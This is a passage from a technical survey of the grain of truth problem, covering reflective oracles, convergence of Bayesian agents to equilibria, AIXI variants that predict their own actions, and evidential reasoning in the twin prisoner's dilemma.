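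The theorem extends this to patient agents. It applies to any finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous density on a short interval. The agents maximise their expected discounted payoffs exactly, and their forecasts depend only on the actions they have seen. If the interval is short enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one agent never learns to predict the other and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. An agent learns to predict the other if its average squared forecast error goes to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

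Patient agents are harder to deal with because they might use complicated conditional policies that involve no randomness. Foster and Young first show that if both agents predicted well, each would at some point expect a payoff close to the value of the game. Neither agent could then strongly favour one action, because the other agent would exploit this, so both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Each must then be indifferent between playing its first action throughout those rounds and playing its second. But if the number of rounds is large, the difference in expected payoff between these two plans steadily increases as the payoffs for the first action increase. The difference can be zero at only one point, and payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution land exactly there with probability zero.

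Learning can also fail outside games like matching pennies. Adding normally distributed random amounts to the payoffs of any finite game has a positive chance of producing a game in which learning fails.

### How much the reply concedes

Wyeth and colleagues give two replies to Foster and Young. First, their own setting doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs, because the reflective class is countable and each policy in it has positive weight. Second, the oracle influences the exact values in the mixture, so it can create the ties that Foster and Young consider infinitely unlikely.

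These replies remove the contradiction. There are only countably many computable payoffs, and any countable set has probability zero under a continuous density. But this also means the convergence theorem covers only games that Foster and Young's theorem allows as exceptions. The oracle can't produce ties for all other games, because an agent makes only one forecast after each history, and there are countably many histories but uncountably many possible payoffs.

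Considering only computable payoffs is fairly reasonable, since anyone who writes an agent as a computer program must specify its payoffs in finitely many bits. But detailed payoffs make the other agents' task harder. If an agent's payoffs contain 100 random bits, ζ gives its policy a weight of very roughly 2^(−100), and each further random bit halves this. The guarantee becomes weaker as the payoffs become more detailed, and it no longer holds when they contain infinitely many random bits.

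Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, so an oracle chosen after nature has drawn the payoffs could have their digits built in. The agents' forecasts would then depend on one another's payoffs from the start, but Foster and Young assume that payoffs are private.

The perturbation also destroys less than it may seem to. *Belief Learning* explains that if matching pennies itself has positive probability, agents that learn to predict each other end up actually randomising. If the payoffs come from a continuous density, each agent's action can be fully determined by its private tastes and still look random to anyone who doesn't know them. An observer may therefore see equilibrium frequencies even though neither agent is randomising.

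A more robust answer is to drop exact optimisation. Noguchi's *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality* (2006) studies agents that maximise expected payoff plus a small bonus for mixing their actions. With one standard choice of bonus, an agent that values heads at 0.51 and tails at 0.49 might play heads 60% of the time instead of always. A slight change in the payoffs then causes only a slight change in behaviour, and exact ties no longer matter. For any ε and any limit on the agents' patience, Noguchi constructs priors with which such agents almost surely reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in every finite repeated game, if the bonuses are small enough. The payoffs can be any real numbers, and the agents don't need to know each other's payoffs.

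The draft is labelled "very preliminary and very incomplete", and its priors are elaborate and designed to make learning succeed. But it supports the view that Foster and Young's theorem depends on perfect rationality, whereas Nachbar's also holds for approximate optimisers. Thompson samplers aren't exact optimisers either, so Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to them. The convergence theorem for Thompson samplers still requires a game that programs with access to the oracle can compute.

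### Speed, and the choice of equilibrium

Neither convergence theorem gives a rate. Dominance bounds the total number of badly wrong forecasts an agent should expect, but they can come at any time, so the bound doesn't establish when play will be close to equilibrium. Wyeth (2026) announced the same two results, again without a rate, in a May seminar titled *The Grain of Truth Problem for (Bayesian) Game Theory and Reinforcement Learning*.

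The theorems also don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and a repeated game usually has many. If the agents are patient, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each agent averages more than the others could hold it to. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.75 for mutual cooperation and 0.25 for mutual defection, suppose that A always cooperates while B defects in every third round. A averages 0.5 and B about 0.83. Both do better than under permanent defection, so the threat of it can keep sufficiently patient agents to this unequal arrangement. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, although both agents would prefer permanent cooperation. Which outcome occurs depends on the agents' priors and the oracle, and the theorems give no reason to expect a good one.

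The outcome can be even worse in an unknown game, where one agent's experiment may send every agent into a trap. This still qualifies as convergence under the theorem. The risk grows with the number of agents experimenting. If each of ten agents independently has a 1% chance of trying the action that leads to the trap in a given period, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, regards the work on reflective oracles as significant progress but criticises exploration by Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler acts on each draw for an entire effective horizon, so if a draw is badly wrong, it can lose almost everything it values at that moment, and it may make many such draws before it converges. Kosoy thinks less risky exploration should be possible under some additional assumptions.

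Kosoy also expects that the convergence result could extend to stronger kinds of equilibrium. One is subgame perfect equilibrium, in which agents play optimally even after histories that never occur. Agents can reach it if they know one another's policies from the start. Another is proper equilibrium, in which the policies must also make sense if agents occasionally make mistakes, with worse mistakes much less likely than milder ones.

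The two wishes are hard to combine. Leike and colleagues argue that learners can't be expected to reach subgame perfection in an unknown environment, because they can't learn about situations they never encounter. An agent could encounter more of them by exploring more, but Kosoy wants to restrain exploration. Kosoy proposes giving agents incomplete models, which constrain what may happen without assigning a probability to everything. A later Alignment Forum post, *fixed points in mortal population games*, likewise names infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents with incomplete models, as a possible way around the grain of truth problem.

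## What changes when an agent must also predict its own actions?

An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that those actions sometimes go wrong, and can treat its choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it may therefore cooperate even if it cares only about its own reward. But it may also fail to start a plan because it wrongly doubts that it will carry it out.

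### An agent outside its world

AIXI predicts its percepts but chooses its actions by planning, so each of its hypotheses takes the actions as an input. In these hypotheses, the environment cannot alter the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so heat, radiation or another agent can change what it does. Researchers at MIRI who study embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of their environments, have long objected to AIXI on these grounds.

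Nate Soares imagined an agent facing a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or crack the box open with a very long calculation and take them all. But the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent heats up. Soares argued that AIXI could never foresee that the calculation would destroy the prizes, because it doesn't know that its thinking takes place in hardware. Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the example is unconvincing, since an approximation of AIXI that controls its own calculations would learn from experience what tends to follow long ones.

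Wyeth prefers the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, because each time it plans to behave properly and assumes that it will. Suppose cleaning such a room properly is worth 1, misbehaving there is worth 0, and working elsewhere is worth 0.6. AIXI expects 1 from going in, so it goes in. An agent that has learned that it behaves properly there only 40% of the time expects 0.4, so it works elsewhere.

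Wyeth and Hutter had earlier devised a patch for this problem, "hardened AIXI", which computes at every step what the agent had intended to do. The agent can then attribute any difference between its intended and actual actions to the environment. Having the agent predict its own actions is a more general remedy.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to do this is to apply Solomonoff's prior M to the whole history, with actions and percepts alternating. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. After history h and action a, it gives the next percept e the probability

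M(h a e) / M(h a),

and it follows the policy that is optimal for these forecasts. Hypotheses now gain weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

Suppose an agent has two equally probable hypotheses about a button. In one, the agent presses the button with probability 0.9 and pressing it gives a reward of 1. In the other, the agent presses it with probability 0.1 and pressing it gives no reward. For joint AIXI, pressing the button raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so the expected reward from pressing is 0.9. AIXI learns only from percepts, so its expected reward would be 0.5.

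Joint AIXI's policy, like AIXI's, isn't lower semicomputable, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour and the usual learning guarantees don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and show that joint AIXI's predictor can then fail even in a simple environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the predictor gives to all the correct rewards so far shrinks to zero. The proof reuses the copying rule with which Lattimore and colleagues showed that Solomonoff's predictor can fail, with actions as the odd bits and rewards as the even ones.

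AIXI's mixture dominates this environment whatever the actions are, so it can't fail this way. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either.

Solomonoff's rescaling partly fixes the problem, as it did for the copying rule. In a deterministic environment, the rescaled predictor learns to forecast the percepts even when an adversary chooses the actions, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. They have proved that joint AIXI's predictor can fail, but they don't know whether the agent would ever choose one of the harmful sequences of actions.

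Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made a more radical proposal in 2012. In its most extreme form, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. They view reflective oracles more favorably, because these put the agent's policy back into the class the agent learns about.

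### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent called Self-AIXI, which keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. One mixture, ξ, forecasts percepts and learns from percepts. The other, ζ, forecasts the agent's actions and learns from those. After history h, the agent takes the action a that maximises

Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) · r + γ · V(ζ, ξ, h a e) ].

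This is AIXI's formula, except that it replaces the best value obtainable after the next percept with V(ζ, ξ, h a e), the value of acting as ζ forecasts. Self-AIXI therefore picks the best current action given how it will probably behave later, without ever searching through long plans.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where some systems train a model to imitate the results of a search that takes a lot of computation, and then use the model to choose actions. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing whether we will follow them.

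The agent can come to plan further ahead even though it improves only one action at a time. Once ζ has learned that the agent always makes the best choice one step ahead, the value estimates include that improvement. Choosing the best action using these estimates is then like planning two steps ahead, and with more learning it becomes like planning three steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's in this way, but their proof relies on two assumptions that they didn't establish.

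One assumption is that the mixture ζ is over a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own. This is a single-agent grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues solve it by taking ζ and ξ to be dominant mixtures over the reflective classes of policies and environments, respectively, with one oracle for both. Self-AIXI's policy then belongs to the reflective class of policies for the same reason that best responses do.

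### Sink or swim

The other assumption is a condition that Catt and colleagues called "reasonable off-policy". It concerns the agent's shortfall, which is the difference between the best value the agent could obtain from some point on and the value of acting as ζ forecasts. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states the condition, from some time on, the expected shortfall after the worst possible next action must stay below a fixed multiple of the expected shortfall after the action the agent really takes. That multiple must be smaller than 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ is 0.9.

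Wyeth gives an example of how the condition can fail. An agent on an island could swim to a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, and once in the water it would certainly choose to swim, but it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying is worth 0.5, that jumping in gives no immediate reward, and that from the water swimming is worth 0.9 and sinking 0. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose, though, that Self-AIXI has never been in the water and that ζ gives swimming a probability of only 60%. Jumping is then worth

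0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.486,

which is less than 0.5. The agent stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum.

If the agent has learned that it always stays, its shortfall is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 after staying and would be 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36 after jumping. The second is 1.16 times the first, which is more than 1/γ, so the condition fails. In this example, it fails for every belief about swimming that makes the agent prefer to stay. The condition therefore rules out exactly the cases in which the agent gets stuck, which supports Wyeth's complaint that it essentially assumes the conclusion.

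Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes, apart from some exotic exceptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this by adapting the idea of a dogmatic prior. For some universal machine and some computable environment, Self-AIXI with a Solomonoff prior doesn't converge to a best response to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth. The same is true of any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The proof relies on a specially chosen machine, so Self-AIXI might still converge with a machine chosen for ordinary reasons. However, nobody has proved the condition for any particular combination of policies and environments.

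An agent can avoid the problem by planning further and further ahead as it gets older. It then relies on forecasts of its own behaviour only for rewards beyond its planning horizon, which matter less and less. The paper proves convergence for such agents without the disputed condition. But this brings back the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid. It also brings back the assumption that the agent will control its actions for the length of the plan, which the nuclear robot needs to be able to doubt.

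### A single reflective prior

Wyeth combines these ideas in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it has one mixture ρ over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The mixture covers all programs that can call a reflective oracle, so it includes the agent's own behaviour. Like Self-AIXI, the agent looks only one step ahead. It takes the action a with the highest expected discounted reward under ρ, given the history h and taking a now.

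An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that something interferes with them. Wyeth considers a world where, in some situations, what the agent does is unrelated to what it chose, and in others there is a small chance that a random action replaces the one it chose. The agent chooses well wherever its choice matters, and elsewhere all choices are equally good. Systematic interference is harder. If something always swaps left and right, the agent chooses left when it wants to go left, but goes right. Wyeth thinks this is reasonable, because a decision theory should tell us which action the agent wants to take if it has control.

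With a reflective oracle, using one joint mixture instead of two separate ones changes only the predictor's initial bias. A program can combine Self-AIXI's two mixtures into a single predictor of the whole history, and another program can split the joint predictor into forecasts of actions and forecasts of percepts. Each predictor therefore dominates the other. The difference in initial bias can still be decisive for an agent, as the dogmatic priors showed.

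Self-reflective AIXI can also get stuck on the island. Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust would prevent this. According to the claimed theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment is nearly optimal if it is nearly certain about how the environment works and about continuing to follow its own decision rule. Wyeth later marked the proof as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

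It is also unclear what happens if the agent reads its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action, and would then have to evaluate each alternative by predicting what would follow from an action it considers nearly impossible. These predictions are always defined, because ρ gives every finite history a positive probability, but nobody has worked out whether they remain sensible as the probabilities become tiny.

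### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a similar approach into a theory of many agents. Its hypotheses, called "universes", give the probability of every history of one agent's actions and percepts. A universe may contain other agents that are also learning. The agent updates its beliefs on both its actions and its percepts, and follows the policy that is optimal for the resulting forecasts of percepts.

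If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, this agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one. The interesting case is a prior under which the agent's policy carries information about the rest of the world. Developers may have built several agents from the same base model, for example, or different agents may have found similar solutions to the same problem. For a universe made up of policy π and environment ν, the paper measures the strength of this link by

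log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ],

where w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the combination, and w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy and with that environment.

Suppose that w(π) and w(ν) are both 1/8 and that w(π, ν) is 1/16. If π and ν were independent, w(π, ν) would be 1/64. The actual weight is four times that, so the link is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The predictor's total error is at most −log₂ w(π, ν), which is 4 bits here instead of the 6 bits under independence. Because this is an upper bound, the actual error need not fall by as much.

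Solomonoff's prior always contains such links, for any choice of universal machine. The description of a universe with two identical agents needs to include their program only once, so it is shorter than the description of a universe with two different agents of the same complexity. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses will therefore take seriously the possibility that others are like itself.

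### The twin prisoner's dilemma

This possibility matters most when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose also that the agent believes that, whatever it does, its opponent will make the same move with probability q. Given that it cooperates, it expects

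3 · q + 0 · (1 − q) = 3q.

Given that it defects, it expects

1 · q + 5 · (1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 7q > 5, or q > 5/7 (about 71%). If the agent is certain that its opponent will match its move, it compares a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

The agents don't need to know in advance that they are copies. In an example from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two identical Bayesian agents repeat the dilemma, and each gives some prior weight to the hypothesis that the other is a copy. They care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. To simplify the example, suppose that the copy hypothesis starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that an unrelated opponent would match the agent's move half the time. Each matching round then doubles the odds that the opponent is a copy.

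| Matching rounds so far | Probability of a copy | q | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% | Defect |
| 1 | 18% | 59% | Defect |
| 2 | 31% | 65% | Defect |
| 3 | 47% | 74% | Cooperate |

Both agents do the same calculation, so their moves always match. They defect three times and then cooperate for ever.

The paper's own version has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a more realistic set of unrelated opponents. Let m be the prior probability that an unrelated opponent would defect forever against an agent that always defects. The agents end up cooperating if the copy hypothesis has an initial weight above m/(1 + m), and otherwise they defect forever. If m is 0.25, for example, the threshold is 20%. Two identical, rational agents can therefore defect against each other forever if they initially think they are unlikely to be alike.

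### Equilibria of embedded agents

Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium holds the other agent's policy fixed when one agent defects. The paper therefore defines a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about its universe, and those beliefs give the true probabilities for the course of play. In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, the believed probability of any event in the course of play may differ from the true one by up to ε.

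The main convergence theorem has four assumptions:

1. The agents repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see one another's actions.
2. Each agent's mixture dominates its true universe, which includes its own policy.
3. Each mixture gives every finite history positive probability, so that the agent has forecasts even for actions it never takes.
4. Each agent follows a policy that is optimal for its forecasts.

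Under these assumptions, for every ε greater than 0, there is a time after which the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game, with probability greater than 1 − ε. Like Kalai and Lehrer's proof, this one relies on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that forecasts converge to the truth. The second assumption is harder to satisfy than for ordinary agents, because an agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior has to cover.

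The conclusion is also weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's. They showed that subjective equilibria can be turned into Nash equilibria with nearly the same play, but the paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding step for embedded equilibria. If all the agents have the same mixture, however, their play approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents agree about how their policies are related, and therefore about what would happen if one of them deviated.

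In unknown games, agents with private observations converge to a version of subjective embedded equilibrium that allows their observations to be correlated. This guarantees very little, since the paper proves that in any game, every set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for suitable beliefs. Each agent need only believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous.

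### The reflective universal inductor

A reflective oracle provides a class of universes with the grain of truth that the convergence theorem assumes. The paper's alternative is the reflective universal inductor, a universal mixture of programs that can consult the mixture's own forecasts. Their oracle answers whether the inductor's probability for the next symbol is above a given threshold, and it too may answer at random in exact borderline cases. The two devices differ in other ways:

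| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | Any program that can call the oracle | One universal mixture of such programs |
| Probability lost when a program stops producing output | The oracle divides it among the possible outputs | The mixture leaves it out |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents must have the same one |
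| Calls for each output symbol | No limit | A limit that the program computes before its first call |
| Planning | Exact, with an infinite horizon | Approximate, with a finite horizon that can grow |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original predictor, because no arbitrary completion enters its forecasts. It also resembles a trained model that several agents consult. Agents that use the inductor can't plan exactly, because calls are limited and computing an exact value can take infinitely many. But they can plan further ahead and more accurately over time, and the paper proves that agents that do so converge to approximate equilibria. The paper doesn't settle whether each prior has only one inductor.

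### Should an agent treat its choice as evidence?

Under causal decision theory, the calculation with q is wrong because an action should be evaluated by its effects, and neither twin's choice affects the other's. Let p be the probability that the other twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3p, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. An agent that finds itself cooperating may have evidence that its twin cooperates too, but on this view that evidence is not a reason to cooperate.

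Some cases strongly favour the causal view. Suppose a gene causes both a fondness for coffee and a serious illness, while coffee itself is harmless. Giving up coffee would be evidence of not having the gene, but it wouldn't remove the gene, so the gene seems a poor reason to abstain. Defenders of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, often reply that people who crave coffee already have evidence of the gene from the craving, and that drinking coffee gives them no more.

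*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* favors evidential decision theory for two reasons. Evidential reasoning allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning doesn't, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. These are good reasons to study evidential agents, but they don't show that such agents choose correctly. The paper also cites philosophers who defend the theory on principle. One of them, Arif Ahmed, argues that causal decision theory leads to inconsistent choices over time.

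A weakness of the evidential account is that each twin's crucial belief, about what would happen if it defected, eventually becomes untestable. Once the twins always cooperate, each becomes certain that it will cooperate, so this belief is conditional on an event of probability zero. The paper defines the belief as the limit of earlier beliefs that still left a small chance of defecting. But the agents observe only mutual cooperation, which is equally compatible with an opponent who would keep cooperating against a defector, giving the defector a payoff of 5.

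Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of reasoning an agent uses. An ordinary Bayesian agent that doesn't know the rules of the game can give weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. With enough weight on that hypothesis, it also learns to cooperate with its twin, but because it mistakenly treats its own cooperation as the cause of the twin's.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that lies between the two theories. It takes each of joint AIXI's hypotheses, keeps only the forecasts of percepts given actions, and updates the hypotheses' weights using percepts alone. The hypotheses can still contain evidential links, but the agent's own actions no longer count for or against them. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's.

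In functional decision theory, a third approach, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of its decision procedure at once. The theory recommends cooperating with an exact copy but doesn't recommend giving up coffee. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* doesn't pursue it because it is hard to formalise for long sequences of decisions.

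## Does it matter which reflective oracle is used, and must everyone share it?

The choice of reflective oracle matters because many oracles satisfy the definition, and in a game with several equilibria, the choice can determine which equilibrium the agents play. The convergence theorems also assume that all the agents use the same oracle, and nobody has given a good reason why independently built agents would share one.

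### Many oracles fit the definition

Oracles can differ in how they complete programs that fail to halt. If a program L loops forever on every input, an oracle can give it any completed probabilities, and these can vary by input. One oracle might treat L as a fair coin. Another might treat L as certain to output 1 on input n if the n-th ordinary program halts, and 0 if it doesn't. With this oracle, a program can decide whether the n-th ordinary program halts by asking the oracle about L on input n. This is consistent with the earlier result that no halting test works with every reflective oracle.

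Wyeth and colleagues show that an arbitrary choice about L never has to conflict with the oracle's answers about other programs. A set of programs is closed if its members query the oracle only about one another. Any answers that satisfy the definition on a closed set extend to a full reflective oracle, by the same fixed point argument with those answers held constant. L makes no queries, so it forms a closed set by itself.

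It follows that every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, namely one that completes L to that measure. No single oracle makes all measures computable, because there are uncountably many measures and only countably many programs. It also follows that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

Oracles can also disagree about programs that always halt. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a program that queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then outputs the answer. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1, and therefore that the program outputs 1. Both r = 1 and r = 0 are consistent, because each makes the oracle's answer correct. So is r = 1/2, because the oracle may randomize when the probability equals the threshold. No other value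 is consistent. If r were 0.7, for example, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make r equal 1.

The average of two reflective oracles may therefore not be reflective. For example, r = 0 and r = 1/2 are both allowed, but their average, r = 1/4, is not. The post adds that no continuous rule can select an oracle as the programs change. Suppose the program sometimes ignores the oracle and outputs a fixed symbol. If it outputs the same symbol this way more than half the time, the oracle has to answer with that symbol. So as the program changes gradually from mostly outputting 0 this way to mostly outputting 1, the oracle's answer has to jump somewhere. Such jumps make it hard to analyse how a small change in one agent's policy would affect the other agents.

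### The oracle selects the equilibrium

Suppose two agents, A and B, choose left or right at the same time, and each gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If B goes left with probability q, A's expected reward is q for going left and 1 − q for going right. So A asks the oracle whether B's program goes left with probability greater than 1/2, and goes left if the answer is 1 and right if it is 0. B does the same with A's program.

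If q is above 1/2, A is certain to go left, and so B is too. If q is below 1/2, both are certain to go right. If q is exactly 1/2, A's probability of going left must also be 1/2, because otherwise the oracle would give B a definite answer. This leaves three possibilities:

| A goes left | B goes left | Expected reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 |
| Never | Never | 1 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 1/2 |

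These are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. The agents run the same programs in all three cases, and only the oracle differs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any single-round game whose payoffs are rational numbers, every reflective oracle makes agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, and for each Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes them play it.

The definition doesn't favour good equilibria. Suppose that matching on the left still gives a reward of 1, but matching on the right gives only 0.1. An oracle can still lead both agents to go right, or it can make each go left with probability 1/11. In the second case, each agent's expected reward is about 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 they would get if both always went right.

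One response is to allow fewer oracles. *MIRIx Stanford report* (2015), the notes of a workshop on reflective oracles, proposes adding a little noise to every oracle call and keeping only those oracles that are limits of reflective oracles for the noisy programs as the noise goes to zero. Game theorists call the corresponding refinement of Nash equilibrium "trembling hand perfect". If the agents get 0 when both go right, this rules out both always going right. Without noise, an agent who is certain that the other will go right gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to switch to left. With noise, the other agent has a small chance of going left, so left is strictly better. But if the agents get 0.1 when both go right, a small chance of error doesn't change which action is better, and all three equilibria remain.

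*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* instead draws the whole oracle at random, which allows more possibilities. In the left-or-right game, a fair coin could decide between an oracle that sends both agents left and one that sends both right. Each agent can infer from its own answer what the other will do, so they always match. Mixtures of these random oracles are also allowed, which solves the averaging problem. But the agents still need to share the coin.

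### What is left for learning to explain

Agents that start out ignorant of one another's programs depend less on the oracle, because their priors also affect what they do. Suppose that A and B run the same learning program and care only about the current round. Each gives 10% of its prior weight to the possibility that the other runs this program. Let r be the program's probability of going left in the first round, and let m be the probability of left according to the other 90% of the weight. Each agent's forecast that the other will go left is

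0.1 × r + 0.9 × m.

As in matching pennies, if m is far enough from 1/2, it determines the first round regardless of r. But if m is 1/2, r can be 0, 1/2 or 1, just as if the agents had known each other's programs. The same three kinds of outcome are possible whenever m is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

The oracle also affects m through how it completes looping programs, so even the agents' first forecasts depend partly on it.

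Learning still plays a large part in bringing agents close to equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if an opponent at rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock in similar games, a Bayesian agent might naturally start with paper instead of randomising. The convergence theorem explains how agents that begin this way come to play almost as they would in an equilibrium. But the shared oracle, not learning, guarantees that their beliefs about one another are mutually consistent to begin with, so it is too strong to claim that equilibrium arises from learning alone. Wyeth and colleagues accordingly say that equilibria arise naturally only to the extent that it is natural to give everyone a common oracle.

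### Why would agents share an oracle?

Suppose A has an oracle that sends both agents left, and B has one that sends both right. A's oracle answers questions about B's program as if B were using A's oracle, so it wrongly predicts that B will go left. For the same reason, B's oracle wrongly predicts that A will go right. A goes left, B goes right, and both get nothing, even though each oracle satisfies the definition of a reflective oracle.

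Different oracles do no harm in a single round of matching pennies between agents that know each other's programs, because that game has only one equilibrium. A mismatch is more serious when agents A and B have to learn about each other, because B's policy might not be computable with A's oracle. A would then give that policy no prior weight and have no guarantee of learning it.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to see how to justify it for people. People should assume that others can reason about as well as they can, and since nobody can reason forever, any chain of "she thinks that I think" must stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. But two people's reasoning could stop in different places, and the theorems require it to stop in the same place for every borderline question about every program.

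The most convincing of the paper's partial replies concerns a single agent that predicts its own behaviour. It makes sense for such an agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment, and there is no other agent that might use a different one.

Another reply is that convergence results should still hold in an environment that doesn't use an oracle, as long as the environment belongs to the reflective class. That class includes all estimable environments, and the same program computes a given estimable measure under any oracle. An agent with an unusual oracle is therefore at no great disadvantage in an ordinary computable world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* similarly notes that, in computable environments, forecasts still converge and the bounds on prediction error still hold under arbitrary completions. But this reply doesn't cover opponents that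 are themselves ideal reasoners, and reflective oracles were introduced to deal with such opponents.

Wyeth and colleagues speculate that members of a common culture, or the parts of one mind, might share an oracle. A convention such as keeping left settles a question that reasoning alone leaves open. For agents that know each other's programs, a few conventions could be enough, because their oracles need to agree only on a closed set that contains those programs. In the left-or-right game, this set has two members. But a learning agent's beliefs cover every program, so the convergence proof requires the oracles to agree on all of them. People also have to learn their culture, so a full explanation would have to include how they came to share it.

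The agents don't need identical oracles, as long as a program with either oracle can estimate the other's answer probabilities to any precision. Such a program could imitate any program that uses the other oracle, so both oracles would have the same reflective class, and each agent could have a grain of truth about the other. But independently built agents have no obvious reason to meet this condition either. The reflective universal inductor would require more sharing, because all the agents would need the same prior.

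### What nobody has proved

Every estimable measure is computable with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other measures are. Each reflective class also contains non-estimable measures, including its own dominant mixture ζ, but these may differ from one oracle to another.

To show that there are others, one would have to find a measure that is not estimable and prove that, for every reflective oracle, some program computes it. It couldn't be the same program each time, because the measure would then be estimable. Finite tables of approximate answers can describe an oracle more and more closely, and Leike and colleagues show that a computer can check whether a table breaks the rules. If one program produced the same measure with every oracle, a computer could estimate that measure to any desired precision by discarding faulty tables until all the remaining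 ones agreed to that precision.

To show that only the estimable measures are computable with every reflective oracle, one would have to find, for each other measure, a reflective oracle with which no program can compute it. A theorem that Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 might supply these oracles. It applies to collections of infinite objects, such as the reflective oracles, for which a program can rule out any object outside the collection by finding a fault in a finite approximation to it. For any uncomputable set of numbers, such a collection has a member with which no program can compute the set. The proof seems to carry over from sets of numbers to probability measures, and if it does, the required oracle exists for every measure that is not estimable.

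Wyeth and colleagues also ask how central reflective oracles are among solutions to the grain of truth problem. One precise version of this question is whether every limit-computable solution that covers all estimable measures can be written in terms of programs with a reflective oracle. If this only means that some reflective class contains all the solution's policies, the answer is trivially yes, because the policies form a countable list and an oracle can store that list in its completion of L, with the input specifying a policy and a history.

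The question is harder if the oracle must also be limit-computable. A proof would have to construct such an oracle from any given solution. It might start from the solution's dominant mixture, since Kusum built a predictor whose forecasts determine an entire reflective class.

A counterexample might be a limit-computable solution that includes the policy of playing heads at step n if the n-th ordinary program halts, and tails otherwise. This policy is limit-computable because one can guess that a program will never halt and change the guess if it does. But no limit-computable reflective oracle can be used to compute the policy, since the argument of Leike and colleagues shows that such an oracle can't decide whether ordinary programs halt. The hard part would be finding best responses to beliefs that include this policy and showing that they are also limit-computable.

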